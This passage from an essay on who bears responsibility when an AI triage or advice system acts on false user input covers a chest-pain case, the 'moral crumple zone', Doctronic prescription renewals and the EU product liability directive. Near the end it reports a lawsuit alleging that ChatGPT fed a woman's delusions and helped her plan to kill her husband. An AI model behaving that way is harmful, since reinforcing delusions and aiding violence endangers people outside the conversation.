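In the chest-pain case, at least four parties could have prevented the injury.

| Party | What they control | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The man | His answers | He denies taking sildenafil after a clear question that explains the danger |
| The developer | How the model behaves, and what buyers know about its limits | It sells the model for triage while knowing that it often skips such questions, and does not tell the hospital |
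| The hospital | The questions, the access to records and the staffing | It leaves out the question, or a pharmacy check it could easily have made |
| The nurse or doctor | The final decision | They see that a pharmacy dispensed sildenafil and give the nitrate without asking |

More than one party can be responsible. If the assistant asks only about "medicines", the man says he takes one tablet, and the summary presents his answer to the nurse as fact, then the hospital and perhaps the developer have failed. The man has also failed, though less seriously, and the nurse may have done nothing wrong.

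She could still be blamed, because she gave the drug. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Having a human approve every decision looks like a safeguard, but it can also leave the reviewer blamed for an error she had no fair chance to catch. A reviewer's share of the blame should depend on what she could see and how much time she had.

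Utah avoided part of this problem by sparing the named prescriber from discipline. That is fair to a doctor who never deals with the patient, provided that responsibility then passes to the company. If it doesn't, the state has widened the gap in responsibility.

The physician who first prescribed a drug may also not know that Doctronic has renewed it. Doctronic does not alert the physician and relies on patients to do so, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports. The company does send the renewal to Surescripts, so it may appear in the physician's records system. But a physician who isn't told about the renewal, and has no reason to look for it, should not be held responsible if it was based on a false statement to someone else's chatbot.

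### When someone else is harmed

Contributory negligence is no defence against a claim by someone who never used the system. If a tenant lies to a housing charity about his eviction date and a family with a real emergency loses its place as a result, the charity can blame the tenant but not the family.

His reasons also matter less to them. He may have lied because he was afraid of sleeping on the street, and that may make people more forgiving, but it does not reduce what anyone owes the family.

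Sometimes the user believes the false story. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, and then helped her plan to kill him. If she sincerely believed he was abusive, she did not falsify her input. Whether she was lying or deluded makes no difference to her husband, who was outside the conversation and could not correct what she said. A developer therefore has more reason to be careful when a user's account, if false, would endanger someone who cannot answer it.

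Under the European directive, a manufacturer may owe less when the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the damage. If one user's lie and a software defect together injure someone else, the victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover a share from the user under national law. The manufacturer, rather than the victim, therefore bears the risk that the user can't pay.

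Even so, the family at the housing charity would probably get nothing, because the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not a lost place in a queue. Only the charity can discover the mistake, by checking a sample of urgent claims afterwards and contacting the people it turned away.
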